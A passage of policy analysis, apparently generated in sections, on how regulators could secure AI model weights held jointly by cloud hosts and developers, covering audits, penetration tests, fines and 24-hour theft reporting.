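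A developer could hardly serve customers in dozens of regions from one enclave. The standard permits several, but each is another site to guard, and the standard doesn't settle how companies could train a single model across distant data centres. A regime would therefore probably need lower security levels for models already on sale and reserve the strictest level for the most dangerous models. Banks' regulators might still want more copies of a model to keep services running, so the law should specify which overseer decides when they disagree.

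One team should examine the host and the developer together. It could start by listing every defence around the weights and asking each company to mark those it is responsible for. Any defence that neither marked would be a gap, and any that both marked would need a closer look, since each might be relying on the other. The team could then test the whole route a thief might take. For example, it could use a developer's stolen password to request access to the weights, and see whether the developer's staff noticed the request and whether the host's network stopped the copying.

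The host would not want to show the developer details of its other customers or its own models. The overseer could keep those details private and give the developer only the findings that affected the developer's weights. The overseer would then have to accept some responsibility for the accuracy of its findings, because the developer could not check the withheld details.

Fines should be based on the turnover of the whole corporate group, and the overseer should be able to restrict individual sites when fines fail. The overseer would also need to weigh the cost of each repair against the harm it prevents, since a large enough fine could push a host into buying protection that is not worth its cost.

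The host and the developer should both report suspected thefts of model weights to the overseer and to each other within 24 hours, without waiting for proof of copying or harm. If someone opens a server overnight, the host may see only a broken seal, while the developer sees an unusual request for an encryption key at about the same time. Either company could dismiss its own evidence as a mistake, but the two pieces of evidence together would give them good reason to investigate.
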